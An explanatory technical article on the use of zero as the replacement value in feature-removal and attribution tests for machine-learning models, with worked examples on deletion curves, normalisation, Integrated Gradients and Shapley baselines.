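# Setting removed inputs to zero in interpretability tests: what it assumes and when it misleads

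## What happens in a feature-removal test, and where does zero come in?

Feature-removal tests measure which parts of an input a machine-learning model depends on. The tester removes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Researchers run these tests on models that classify photographs, chest X-rays, time series and rows of a table, sometimes to explain one prediction and sometimes to grade the methods that produce explanations. Almost no model can run with a gap in its input, so the tester has to fill the gap with another value, most commonly zero. This is called zero masking, and it takes only one line of code. But the model then receives a complete input in which some of the numbers are zero, which is different from an input with something missing.

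### The model, its scores and the gap

These tests are usually run on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It takes in a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_N), and returns one number for each class, called the class score. The scores are often probabilities that add up to one. A feature is any part of the input that the tester can remove separately, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word, a time point, or a table column.

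An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction, and an attribution method computes these scores. For an image, the attributions form a heatmap. People want a heatmap to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses, but human judgement is a poor guide to whether it does. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. A network may recognise the car partly by the road. A heatmap that marks the road is then correct, but it scores worse when compared with a box that a person has drawn around the car. A removal test avoids this problem by hiding the road and checking whether the model's score for "car" falls.

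Hiding it is the awkward part. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, point out, most models need all their features to make a prediction, so a tester cannot simply withhold one. A network whose first layer multiplies 784 pixel values by 784 sets of weights has no setting for 783. What the tester needs is a second function, F, whose output depends only on the features that remain, and the trained model f does not supply one. The tester has to build it. With zero masking the recipe is

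F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0),

where x_S stands for the features that remain and every other feature takes the value zero. The value that goes where a removed feature was is the baseline. (Papers in this field also use "baseline" for a rival method or a random ordering that serves as a comparison; "control" is the clearer word for that.) Covert and colleagues count 26 explanation methods that rest on some form of removal, and the fillings range from constants and blur to averages over many plausible values.

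### One deletion test, step by step

A made-up classifier with four features computes z = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ + 0·x₄ − 1 and turns z into a probability for the class of interest, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the input (1, 3, 0.5, 2), z = 3 and p ≈ 0.95.

Suppose an attribution method scores each feature by multiplying its weight by its value, which gives 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The ranking is x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. The tester sets the top-ranked feature to zero, reruns the model and records the probability, then repeats this for each feature down the list, leaving the earlier ones at zero.

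| Features set to zero | Input to the model | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 3, 0.5, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| x₁ | (0, 3, 0.5, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| x₁, x₂ | (0, 0, 0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | (0, 0, 0, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| all four | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |

Plotting the probability against the fraction of features removed (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1) gives the deletion curve. The area under it, with straight lines between the points, is 0.50. A small area means the probability falls early and steeply, so a lower area is better in a deletion test.

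The number means little alone. The natural control is removing features from the same input in random order, which averages 0.67. Removing them from the lowest attribution up, called least-relevant-first, gives 0.95, 0.95, 0.92, 0.73 and 0.27, with an area of 0.80. The opposite order is called most-relevant-first. A good ranking should produce a quick collapse under most-relevant-first removal and a long plateau under least-relevant-first removal.

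An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores features, highest attribution first. A good ranking makes the score rise early, so a higher area is better. In the example, the score is 0.27 with all four features at zero, then 0.73, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.95 as they are restored, which gives an area of 0.80. Least-relevant-first deletion must give the same area because it passes through the same masked inputs in reverse order. Insertion therefore adds information to that test only when it starts from a different baseline.

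Many papers start insertion elsewhere. *TimeREISE* (2022), which tests explanations of time-series models, starts from a series of mean values. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts from a pure black image, and favours deletion over insertion because the early steps of deletion stay much closer to a real picture than a black image does.

So far the measured quantity has been the class score for one input. Another common choice is accuracy over a dataset, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly after the same fraction of each has been removed. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) uses accuracy and replaces removed pixels with black, and *TimeREISE* also computes its areas from accuracy. The class score can fall without the model giving any more wrong answers. If the classifier in the example has two classes and picks the likelier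 one, setting x₁ to zero lowers the probability by 0.22 but leaves the decision unchanged, and accuracy drops only when x₂ is removed. Accuracy therefore misses evidence that the model used but didn't need to reach the same decision.

### From a drop to a conclusion

The test rests on a short inference. If the output drops a lot when a feature goes, the feature mattered to the model; if the output stays where it was, the feature did not matter. The simplest version, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call Occlusion-1, uses the drop itself as the attribution:

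attribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0).

Both terms on the right are outputs for complete inputs, so their difference is the effect of replacing one value with another. This equals the effect of losing xᵢ only if the baseline value provides no evidence for or against the class. That condition holds by construction in the made-up classifier, because setting an input to zero removes its term from the sum and changes nothing else, but it isn't guaranteed in a trained network.

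Without the premise, both halves of the inference can fail. A baseline that counts as evidence against the class produces a drop even when the original content was irrelevant, while one that resembles the content it replaces produces no drop even when that content was decisive. The masked input may also be so unlike the training data (out-of-distribution) that training never constrained the model's output on it.

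Even with a perfectly neutral baseline, removing one feature may change the output very little when several features carry the same evidence. Ancona and colleagues show this by covering parts of an image with grey patches of different sizes. Only the larger patches gave attributions that concentrated on the main subject. A small change in output after removing a single pixel is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that pixel, whatever value replaces it.

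### Which value did the original papers use?

Later papers often describe the early removal tests as if they had all blacked out or zeroed the input. Most of them did neither.

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using the surroundings, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Although the square was grey, Covert and colleagues list occlusion among the methods that set features to zero. Ancona and colleagues also use zero in Occlusion-1, which builds on the same work.

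Covering part of an image with a mid-grey square can be nearly the same as setting those pixels to zero. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image, pixel by pixel, before feeding pictures to the network. After that subtraction, zero is the average colour at each position, which is roughly mid-grey, and black is a large negative number. In a pipeline without the subtraction, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, zero is black. "We set the pixels to zero" can therefore describe two different pictures, and a reader has to know at which stage of processing the pixels were set to zero.

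*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) introduced pixel-flipping, the first of these procedures to remove pixels in order of their attribution. The experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, rescaled so that white was −1 and black was 1. Flipping a pixel meant multiplying it by −1, which turned white to black and black to white. Zero, a middle grey on this scale, was not used as a replacement value. The score for the true digit fell quickly when the pixels with the highest attributions were flipped, and only slowly when pixels with attributions near zero were flipped.

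However, flipping a pixel can add evidence as well as remove it. Bach and colleagues report that flipping the top-scored pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because some of those pixels were blank paper that had counted as evidence for the 3. The classifier lost evidence for one digit and gained evidence for the other at the same time, and the curve cannot separate the two effects. They also recognized that no single fill would work for all photographs. A grey box may hide a flower well enough, but it will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

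Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), and gave the most-relevant-first order its name. They replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels, rather than single pixels, with random values from a uniform distribution. They chose noise because they thought a region should count as relevant if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. For each image they replaced 100 patches, 15.7% of the area, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of the randomness.

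Their summary figure is the area over the curve, an average of the drops:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. They then averaged over 5,040 images per dataset. Here higher is better; the four-feature example scores 0.43. Samek and colleagues also ran random orderings as a control, and on one of their three datasets the heatmaps made from plain gradients did worse than random.

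RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, uses zero explicitly and gave the deletion and insertion tests the form that most later work copies. Its attribution method, also called RISE, multiplies an image by thousands of random masks that dim pixels down to zero, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image. For the deletion test, the main text describes setting pixels to "constant values", and the pseudo-code in the appendix uses 0 as the constant. The same pseudo-code starts the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image.

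The RISE paper uses blur for insertion because restoring an oval region onto a plain canvas might create a sharp outline, absent from the photograph, that leads the classifier to report a balloon. Blur avoids such outlines, and it also raised the insertion scores of every method compared. For deletion, the paper uses a constant value instead, since a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. However, the concern about spurious outlines also applies to a constant-valued hole. With ResNet50, a standard image network, RISE had the best deletion score at 0.108, while LIME was next best at 0.122.

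The meanings of these names have since shifted. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, a study of chest X-rays, describes pixel-flipping as inverting a pixel's intensity or changing its colour, but in their test on 70 scans, the researchers set pixels or whole segments to zero.

### Zero in current work

Zero is now a common baseline, as *BEExAI* illustrates. In that paper, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) present a software library for comparing attribution methods on tabular data. They call a constant the most common kind of baseline, "often zero, the mean or the median" of the feature, and use zero in their own benchmarks on about 50 datasets. They justify this in one sentence, saying that zero suits neural networks best because, once the weights multiply it, the prediction is empirically close to zero.

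That argument covers only part of what they tested, because their results also include XGBoost, which combines decision trees. A tree compares a feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right. There is no weight for a zero to cancel, so it falls on one side of the threshold like any other number. Sithakoul and colleagues say that the effect of the baseline on their metrics needs more research.

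Zero can also enter one step earlier, when attributions are computed. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied which words in a prompt lead a language model to classify it as a test instead of real use. They used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that follows the model's output along a straight line from a baseline to the real input and divides the total change among the features. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of numbers, its embedding, and their baseline was an input whose embeddings were all zeros. This differs from a removal test, in which a word is deleted and the model is rerun. But the scores add up to the output for the prompt minus the output for the zeros (exactly in theory, approximately with the 50 steps they used), so the baseline affects the total that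 the method divides among the words. Singh and Chaudhary then built a dictionary of phrases from those scores and used it to rewrite prompts.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the all-zeros vector as a common reference point and note that many gradient implementations use it. They ask authors to report the reference point alongside the heatmap, because the attributions are meaningful only relative to it.

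## When does setting a feature to zero remove it?

Researchers usually choose zero because they take it to mean "no information". That phrase covers four different claims, and one can be true of a feature while the other three are false.

| Claim | What zero is supposed to do | A feature for which it holds | A feature for which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | make the term wᵢxᵢ vanish and change nothing else | any feature in a plain weighted sum | b in the product (b − 3)(c + 2) |
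| Statistical | stand for the feature's average value | a table column after subtraction of its mean | a person's height in inches |
| Semantic | encode absence | the count of a word in a review | gender, with men coded as 0 |
| Learned | match what the model met in training as "missing" | an unrated film, in a recommender trained with zeros for unrated films | a pixel, in a classifier trained only on complete images |

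The claims can also conflict. Suppose the word "excellent" appears 0.3 times in the average film review. In the raw counts, a review without the word has a value of zero, so zero represents absence but is not the average. If the modeller subtracts the mean from the column, as is routine for neural networks, zero becomes the average and absence becomes −0.3. Setting the feature to zero therefore removes the word if the model uses raw counts, but sets it to the average of 0.3 occurrences if the model uses centered ones.

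Sometimes zero has no special meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction about a man. If men are coded as 0, an all-zero baseline gives gender an attribution of 0, as if being male made no difference. Recoding men as 1, and adjusting the model so that it still makes the same prediction, changes the attribution to −10.

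### The linear case

A linear model makes the difference between these claims easy to calculate. It adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and a constant b called the bias:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N.

Setting feature i to zero removes one term and leaves the others alone. Replacing it with its average μᵢ leaves wᵢμᵢ in its place. The two drops are therefore

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = wᵢxᵢ,

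f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = μᵢ) = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

The two expressions differ by wᵢμᵢ, so for any feature the model uses, they agree only if μᵢ = 0. The second is also the feature's Shapley value in a linear model, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). (A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features.) Chen and colleagues point out that the first expression implicitly compares xᵢ with 0, although it appears to need no baseline.

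Whether it makes sense to compare against zero depends on the feature. Ancona and colleagues use a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. Setting each investment to zero in turn lowers C by $105,000 and $10,000. Zero clearly means not investing here, and the first investment did contribute more. If the average customer puts $95,000 in the first and $200 in the second, replacing each investment with its average lowers C by $5,250 and $8,000, which reverses the ranking. Both results are correct, because zeroing explains why the investor has this much capital instead of none, while using averages explains why the investor has more than a typical customer.

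Setting a feature to zero is the same as replacing it with its average when the data is centred, meaning that each column has an average of zero. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fit a linear model to a standard diabetes dataset whose columns are already centred. The model's constant term is 154.15, close to the average outcome in the data, so a row of zeros gets the prediction for an average patient.

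Even so, an average patient may not be a possible one. The mean of a gender column falls between the values for male and female, and Chen and colleagues note that such a value never occurs in the data. This is not a problem for a linear model, but it can be for a more flexible one, which was never trained on it.

### Adding a constant changes the drop

Take one feature with weight w = 2 and value x = 0.5. Setting it to zero lowers the output by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Now add c = 1 to this feature in every input, and subtract wc = 2 from the bias to compensate. The new value is 1.5, and the model's output is

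2 × 1.5 + (b − 2) = 2 × 0.5 + b,

exactly as before. The same holds for every other input, so no prediction changes. But setting the feature to zero now lowers the output by 2 × 1.5 = 3.

The measured importance of the feature has tripled, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. With c = −1 the drop would be −1, and the feature would appear to count against the prediction. The shift can also change how features rank. A second feature with a drop of 1.5 ranks above this one before the shift, but below it once this one's measured importance has tripled.

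Zero on the new scale is −1 on the old one, so setting the feature to zero is now a different replacement. Replacing it with the mean avoids this problem because the mean shifts with the data: (x + c) − (μ + c) = x − μ.

Celsius and Fahrenheit place zero at different temperatures, so the effect of zeroing a reading depends on the scale. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.9 for each degree Celsius, and the reading is 20 °C. Zeroing the reading lowers the output by 18. In Fahrenheit, the same reading is 68 °F and the equivalent weight is 0.5, so zeroing lowers the output by 34. The first test compares the reading with the freezing point of water, and the second compares it with about −18 °C.

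Sundararajan and Najmi propose an axiom, affine scale invariance, under which a feature's units and zero point should not determine its attribution. The axiom requires the user to convert the baseline together with the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the rule formally. If T converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, the attributions for input x, baseline x′ and model F must equal those for T(x), T(x′) and the model that converts back to Fahrenheit before applying F. A tester who always uses the number zero as the baseline skips the conversion of x′. This is harmless when the new unit only stretches the scale, as from metres to centimetres, because zero stays where it was, but it matters whenever the zero point moves. The paper also notes that any baseline can be turned into zero by some rescaling, so a reader can't interpret a zero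 baseline without knowing the scale.

### The same digits on two scales

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the effect of such a shift on a network trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and reached 98.3% accuracy. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and only the first-layer biases changed, from b to b − wᵀm, where m is the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs for every pair of corresponding images.

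Plain gradients also gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, because the slope of the output at each pixel had not changed. The heatmaps differed for gradient × input, which multiplies that slope by the pixel's value, for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, and for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and is equivalent to using a zero reference. Integrated Gradients gave the same heatmap for both networks when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the data.

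Kindermans and colleagues tested attribution methods, not removal tests, but the problem carries over directly. Digits in this dataset commonly appear on one of three scales, and a zero pixel is something different on each:

| Pixel scale | Background | Pen stroke | A pixel set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | becomes background |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | becomes pen stroke |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 | becomes mid-grey |

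A deletion test erases the digit on the first scale, but on the second it leaves the digit unchanged and fills in the background. Two networks that classify every digit the same way can therefore produce quite different deletion curves.

A black baseline isn't a general solution either. When the researchers shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps from both versions of Integrated Gradients. They then used a shift based on a hand-drawn cat, limited to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and the cat appeared in the heatmaps from several methods. This is evidence that someone could manipulate a heatmap on purpose. The plain change of scale is more worrying for ordinary work, because all three scales in the table are normal choices.

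It is also fair to attribute these failures to the baseline rather than to the formula for Integrated Gradients. If the researchers had added the same pattern to the baseline as to the images, the heatmaps would have matched. They acknowledge that normalising the data first would cancel many such shifts, but say this falls well short of a systematic way to choose the baseline.

### Before and after normalisation

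Setting a pixel in a photograph to zero makes it black if done before normalisation and mid-grey if done after, because normalisation changes the scale. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly use pixel values that start between 0 and 1 and are then normalised separately for each colour channel. For the red channel, this means subtracting the mean of 0.485 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.229, so a black pixel's value becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ −2.12. A zero inserted after this step corresponds to a raw red value of 0.485. Setting all three channels to zero at this point gives the average colour of the dataset, a dull grey.

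These two fills can push the network in opposite directions:

| Raw red value | Normalised value | Change if set to black before normalisation | Change if set to zero after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (dark) | −1.68 | −0.44 | +1.68 |
| 0.9 (bright) | 1.81 | −3.93 | −1.81 |

Setting the dark pixel to black darkens it slightly, while setting it to the average colour brightens it much more. Using black in a test therefore tends to make shadows seem unimportant, and using the average colour tends to do the same for mid-tones.

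Other pipelines scale their inputs differently. Ancona and colleagues scaled all their images to between −1 and 1, so their zero corresponds to a raw value of 0.5. That is close to the average for photographs, so the statistical claim roughly holds for them, but it is far from the average for digits because most of a digit image is blank background at −1.

### Biases, thresholds and negative evidence

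Setting a feature to zero exactly removes its contribution to a weighted sum. But a neural network computes many weighted sums, adds a bias to each and passes the results through a non-linear function before the next layer does the same.

A linear model still outputs its bias, b, when every feature is zero. The four-feature classifier in the previous section had a bias of −1, so it gave a probability of 0.27 rather than 0.5 after the tester removed every feature. Some non-linear functions also give a non-zero output when their input is zero. The sigmoid function turns zero into 0.5, so a hidden unit that uses it still sends half its maximum output to the next layer when its input is zero. ReLU, the most common choice, leaves zero unchanged, because it only replaces negative numbers with zero.

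With ReLU, setting a feature to zero can mislead when the feature counts against the output. Take f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, which gives an output of 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 3. This removes the term −x₂ from the sum, as the arithmetic claim says, but zero is also the value of x₂ that gives the highest output, unless x₂ can be negative. If x₂ averages 2, replacing it with that average would not change the output. Ancona and colleagues found the same effect in a trained digit classifier, where covering pixels that counted as negative evidence increased the score. In a deletion test, such increases can cancel out real drops from other features removed at the same step.

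Setting a feature to zero causes a different error when the model multiplies features. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either feature to zero brings the output to 0, so each appears responsible for all of it, and the two drops add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline credits each feature with ½. For the same prediction, a baseline of (1, 0) credits x₁ with 0 and x₂ with 1.

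In other functions, the value that switches a feature off isn't zero. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives this one:

y = P + Q + f, where P = (a − 0.5)(b − 3)(c + 2) and Q = (a + 0.5)(d − 3)(e + 2).

Setting a to 0.5 cancels P, and setting it to −0.5 cancels Q. Setting it to 0 cancels neither and leaves both at half strength with opposite signs. The cancelling value is 3 for b and d, −2 for c and e, and 0 only for f. On a dataset of German credit applicants, the paper reports that attributions computed with zero or mean baselines usually conflicted with those from all the other baselines it tried, including one it proposes. That dataset has no known right answer, so the conflict shows that the choice of baseline matters but not which baseline is correct.

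How badly the arithmetic claim fails depends on how non-linear the model is in practice. Ancona and colleagues prove that the attribution methods they compare can match the drop in output for every possible subset of zeroed features only if the model behaves linearly. One of their trained networks, a shallow one that classified film reviews as positive or negative, behaved almost linearly. The sum of the attributions tracked the measured drop almost perfectly for nearly every number of removed words. Each word contributed more or less independently, so zeroing a word removed its contribution and little else.

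### What dropout does and doesn't teach

People sometimes defend zero masking on the grounds that many networks were trained with dropout, which sets a random share p of the units in a layer to zero at every step so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Dropout partly supports the claim that a network has learned to treat zero as missing, but its zeros differ from those in a removal test.

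The main difference between dropout and a removal test is that dropout rescales the inputs it keeps. Consider a unit that adds up 100 inputs, each contributing 0.1, for a total of 10. If dropout removes half of them, the rest add up to 5. Dropout therefore multiplies the remaining inputs by 1/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. Here that factor is 2, which brings the total back to 10 on average. A removal test that zeroes half the inputs doesn't rescale the rest, so the unit receives a total of 5, which was rare during dropout training.

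The correction in dropout is only approximate. In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe dropout as zero-filling applied to hidden layers, and point out that the number of surviving units varies from step to step while the multiplier stays fixed. With 100 units and p = 0.5, the number of survivors is typically within 5 (10%) of the expected 50. With p = 0.9, it is typically within 3 (30%) of the expected 10.

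Dropout usually zeroes hidden units at random, whereas a removal test zeroes inputs, often whole patches of neighbouring pixels, starting with the most important. Training a network on masked inputs would better support the claim that it has learned to treat zeros as missing inputs.

### The case for zero

Setting a feature to zero is practical because it requires neither a reference dataset nor a second model to generate replacement values. It also involves no random draws, so each masked input needs only one run of the model, and other researchers can reproduce the result exactly if the paper states which scale the zero is on. Ancona and colleagues considered averaging over plausible replacement values for image patches, but judged it extremely slow for a marginal improvement.

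They also give a principled reason for using zero. If a network has no biases and its non-linear functions all turn zero into zero, an all-zero input gives every class a score of exactly zero. These scores convert to equal probabilities, so the network favours no class, which is a reasonable definition of having no information. Real networks do have biases, but the researchers report that the output for an all-zero input is often near zero. They conclude that zero is "reasonable, although arbitrary". Sithakoul and colleagues rely on much the same observation.

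However, a score near zero is not always neutral for the person using the model. A bank that approves loans only above a predicted repayment probability of 0.9 would clearly reject an applicant at 0.5, even though a two-class model favours neither outcome at that point. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) argue that the baseline should be an input for which the model's output equals the user's decision threshold. The bank would then explain each decision relative to an applicant at 0.9.

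The bigger limitation is that the argument covers only the input in which every feature is zero. A deletion test reaches that input only at its last step, and an attribution method that removes one feature at a time never reaches it. The other inputs mix real values with zeros, and a neutral output for the all-zero input doesn't show how the model behaves on them. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) meets the condition because it has no bias and outputs exactly zero when both features are zero, yet its output tripled in the earlier example when only x₂ was set to zero.

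Yi and colleagues studied partly zeroed inputs directly, in the setting of datasets with missing values. They began with a simplified network with no biases or non-linear functions, random weights, and features missing at random. For this network, they prove that the average output is

E[output] = C · μₓ · μₘ,

where C depends on the size of the layers and their average weights, μₓ is the average value of the features, and μₘ is the share of features present. Zeroing half the features halves the average output, whatever those features contained.

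If the features are centred, μₓ in the formula is zero and the average output no longer depends on how many are missing. Zero masking is therefore better justified after normalisation than before it. But centring does not fully solve the problem in a network with ReLU units, for which the researchers can prove only a lower bound on the average output. Zeroing centred features still narrows the spread of the sums that enter each unit, and the average output of a ReLU depends on that spread. If a unit has no bias and adds up many independent centred inputs, zeroing half of them cuts its average output by about 29%.

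The effect also appears in trained networks. Yi and colleagues picked a random patient from a hospital dataset and varied how many of the patient's test results the network received, setting the rest to zero. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of results, although the data contained no such trend. When they rescaled each input according to how many results were present, the prediction stayed level, which suggests that the number of zeros caused the trend.

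This happened even though the network had trained on records with zeros in place of missing results, and so could have learned what a zero meant. A network can also rank patients well overall while its output for any one of them depends on how many entries are blank. The researchers saw a similar trend on health-insurance records, where they trained networks to identify five diseases, yet filling the gaps with zeros worked about as well as filling them with averages. For diabetes, the chance that the network ranked a random patient with the disease above one without it was 0.912 with either method.

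## Where does zero carry information of its own?

Zero is often a real observation: a black pixel, a word that never appears, a patient without a cough. A model may rely heavily on such values, and zero masking cannot show it. If xᵢ is already 0, setting it to 0 returns the same input, so

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = f(x) − f(x) = 0.

This argument holds for any f, whether it is a deep network, a decision tree or a linear formula. The feature's measured importance is exactly zero, however much f uses it.

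### An absent symptom that decides the diagnosis

Doctors treat the absence of a cough as one sign that bacteria, and not a virus, caused a sore throat. A made-up classifier might use three features, each coded 1 for present and 0 for absent:

z = 0.5 + fever + swollen glands − 4 × cough,

with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the probability of a bacterial infection. A patient with a fever and swollen glands but no cough has z = 2.5 and p = 0.92.

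| Feature | Patient's value | Probability after zeroing | Drop | Probability if the patient had the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Swollen glands | 1 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Cough | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.18 |

Cough is the only feature that could reverse this diagnosis by itself, and it is the only one with no measured importance.

A deletion test makes this worse, because it penalises an attribution method for ranking the features correctly. Suppose one method ranks cough first, then fever and glands. Removing the features in that order gives probabilities of 0.92, 0.92, 0.82 and 0.62, with an area under the curve of 0.84. A method that ranks cough last gets 0.92, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.62, with an area of 0.74. The second method scores better, because a lower area counts as better in this test.

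The result also depends on how the symptom is coded. If the column is called "no cough", the same patient has a 1 in it, and zeroing it in an equivalent model lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.18, a drop of 0.74. Zeroing the original cough column changes nothing for this patient because the value is already 0, but replacing it with the column's average does show an effect. If 60% of patients with sore throats cough, the probability falls to 0.52, a drop of 0.40.

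More elaborate attribution methods have the same problem if they use zero as the baseline. Izzo and colleagues point out that a binary feature whose value is zero always gets a Shapley value of zero under this baseline, because adding it changes nothing, whichever other features are present.

Zero commonly carries information in categorical data. Many pipelines store blood group as four columns, one each for A, B, AB and O, so every patient has one 1 and three 0s. Zero masking can measure the effect of the group the patient has, but doing so creates a patient with no blood group. It can't measure the effect of the groups the patient lacks, because those columns are already 0.

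### Dark pixels and black baselines

In images the blind spot covers whatever has the same colour as the baseline. Integrated Gradients shows why, because its formula contains the difference from the baseline as a factor:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α moves from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to pixel i along that line. With a black baseline on a scale from 0 to 1, x′ᵢ = 0, so the method multiplies the average slope by the pixel's brightness and gives a black pixel an attribution of zero, however large the slope.

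Nearly black pixels also lose most of their attribution. A pixel with a brightness of 0.02 and an average slope of 5 gets an attribution of 0.10, while one with a brightness of 0.9 and an average slope of 0.2 gets 0.18, even though the output is 25 times as sensitive to the first pixel.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) demonstrates this on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network correctly recognised a killer whale, but the heatmap did not highlight the black parts of the whale. The article also lets readers pick a different baseline colour for a photograph. Whichever colour they pick, pixels of that colour disappear from the heatmap, even where they belong to the main object. A baseline of zeros after normalisation has the same problem with mid-grey objects.

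They also give a medical example, in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives that reading no importance.

Whether this is a mistake is debatable. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that the inventors of Integrated Gradients knew about it and considered it part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature should not get credit. That is reasonable if the baseline value stands for absence. The same pixel value arguably stands for absence in the blank background of a drawing, but it doesn't in the skin of a killer whale.

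A baseline can avoid the multiplication by zero by using the value furthest from each pixel's own, so that black pixels are compared with white. But such a baseline contains a lot of information about the image, so it no longer represents missing content. Random noise has the blind spot wherever a random pixel matches the real one, though averaging over many noise images reduces it. Sturmfels and colleagues tested several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the top-scored pixels with either average values or blur. Attributions from uniform noise and from randomly drawn training images did better than most others. A blurred baseline did equally well, but only when the test also removed pixels by blurring. Sturmfels and colleagues do not recommend any one baseline as best.

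A deletion test that blacks out pixels would not reveal that the whale is missing from the attributions. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns no attribution to pixels that are already black, and the test cannot change those pixels.

### Tables: which baseline finds the important columns?

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared baselines on five tabular datasets with between 11 and 561 features: movement sensors, credit-card fraud, crime in US communities, spam email and COMPAS, which records criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. They computed attributions with KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, which estimate Shapley values; DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through a network; and Integrated Gradients. They applied KernelSHAP to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and the other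 methods to a network with one hidden layer. They kept the network shallow because deeper ones tend to absorb noise in the input, which would have obscured differences between baselines.

For each baseline, they replaced the highest-scored features with random noise and measured the fall in F1, a score that combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positives it finds. Noise changes features that are already zero, so the test could measure their effect too.

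All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline. Attributions computed with random values from each feature's range, or with the values furthest from the input, were often little or no better than a random ranking. Four other choices did well overall: a constant, a blurred copy of the row, noise centred on the row's own values, and samples from the training data. No baseline was best everywhere, and on the fraud data they all performed equally well. Haug and colleagues call the impact of the baseline potentially "dramatic", but they report it as curves rather than effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much worse a poor choice would make the attributions.

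The good result for a constant is only weak support for zero, because Haug and colleagues standardised every continuous column, which made zero the column's average. Few entries in such a column are exactly zero, so the blind spot affects patients or customers who are close to average rather than those who lack something. This does not hold for raw counts and yes/no columns, where zero can mean that something is absent. Haug and colleagues also warn that for a feature with categories numbered 0 to 3, zero is one of the categories, and an attribution based on it would be meaningless.

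Izzo and colleagues base their baseline on a neutral prediction instead of a missing value. They use an input for which the model's output equals the user's decision threshold, which they call the neutrality value, α.

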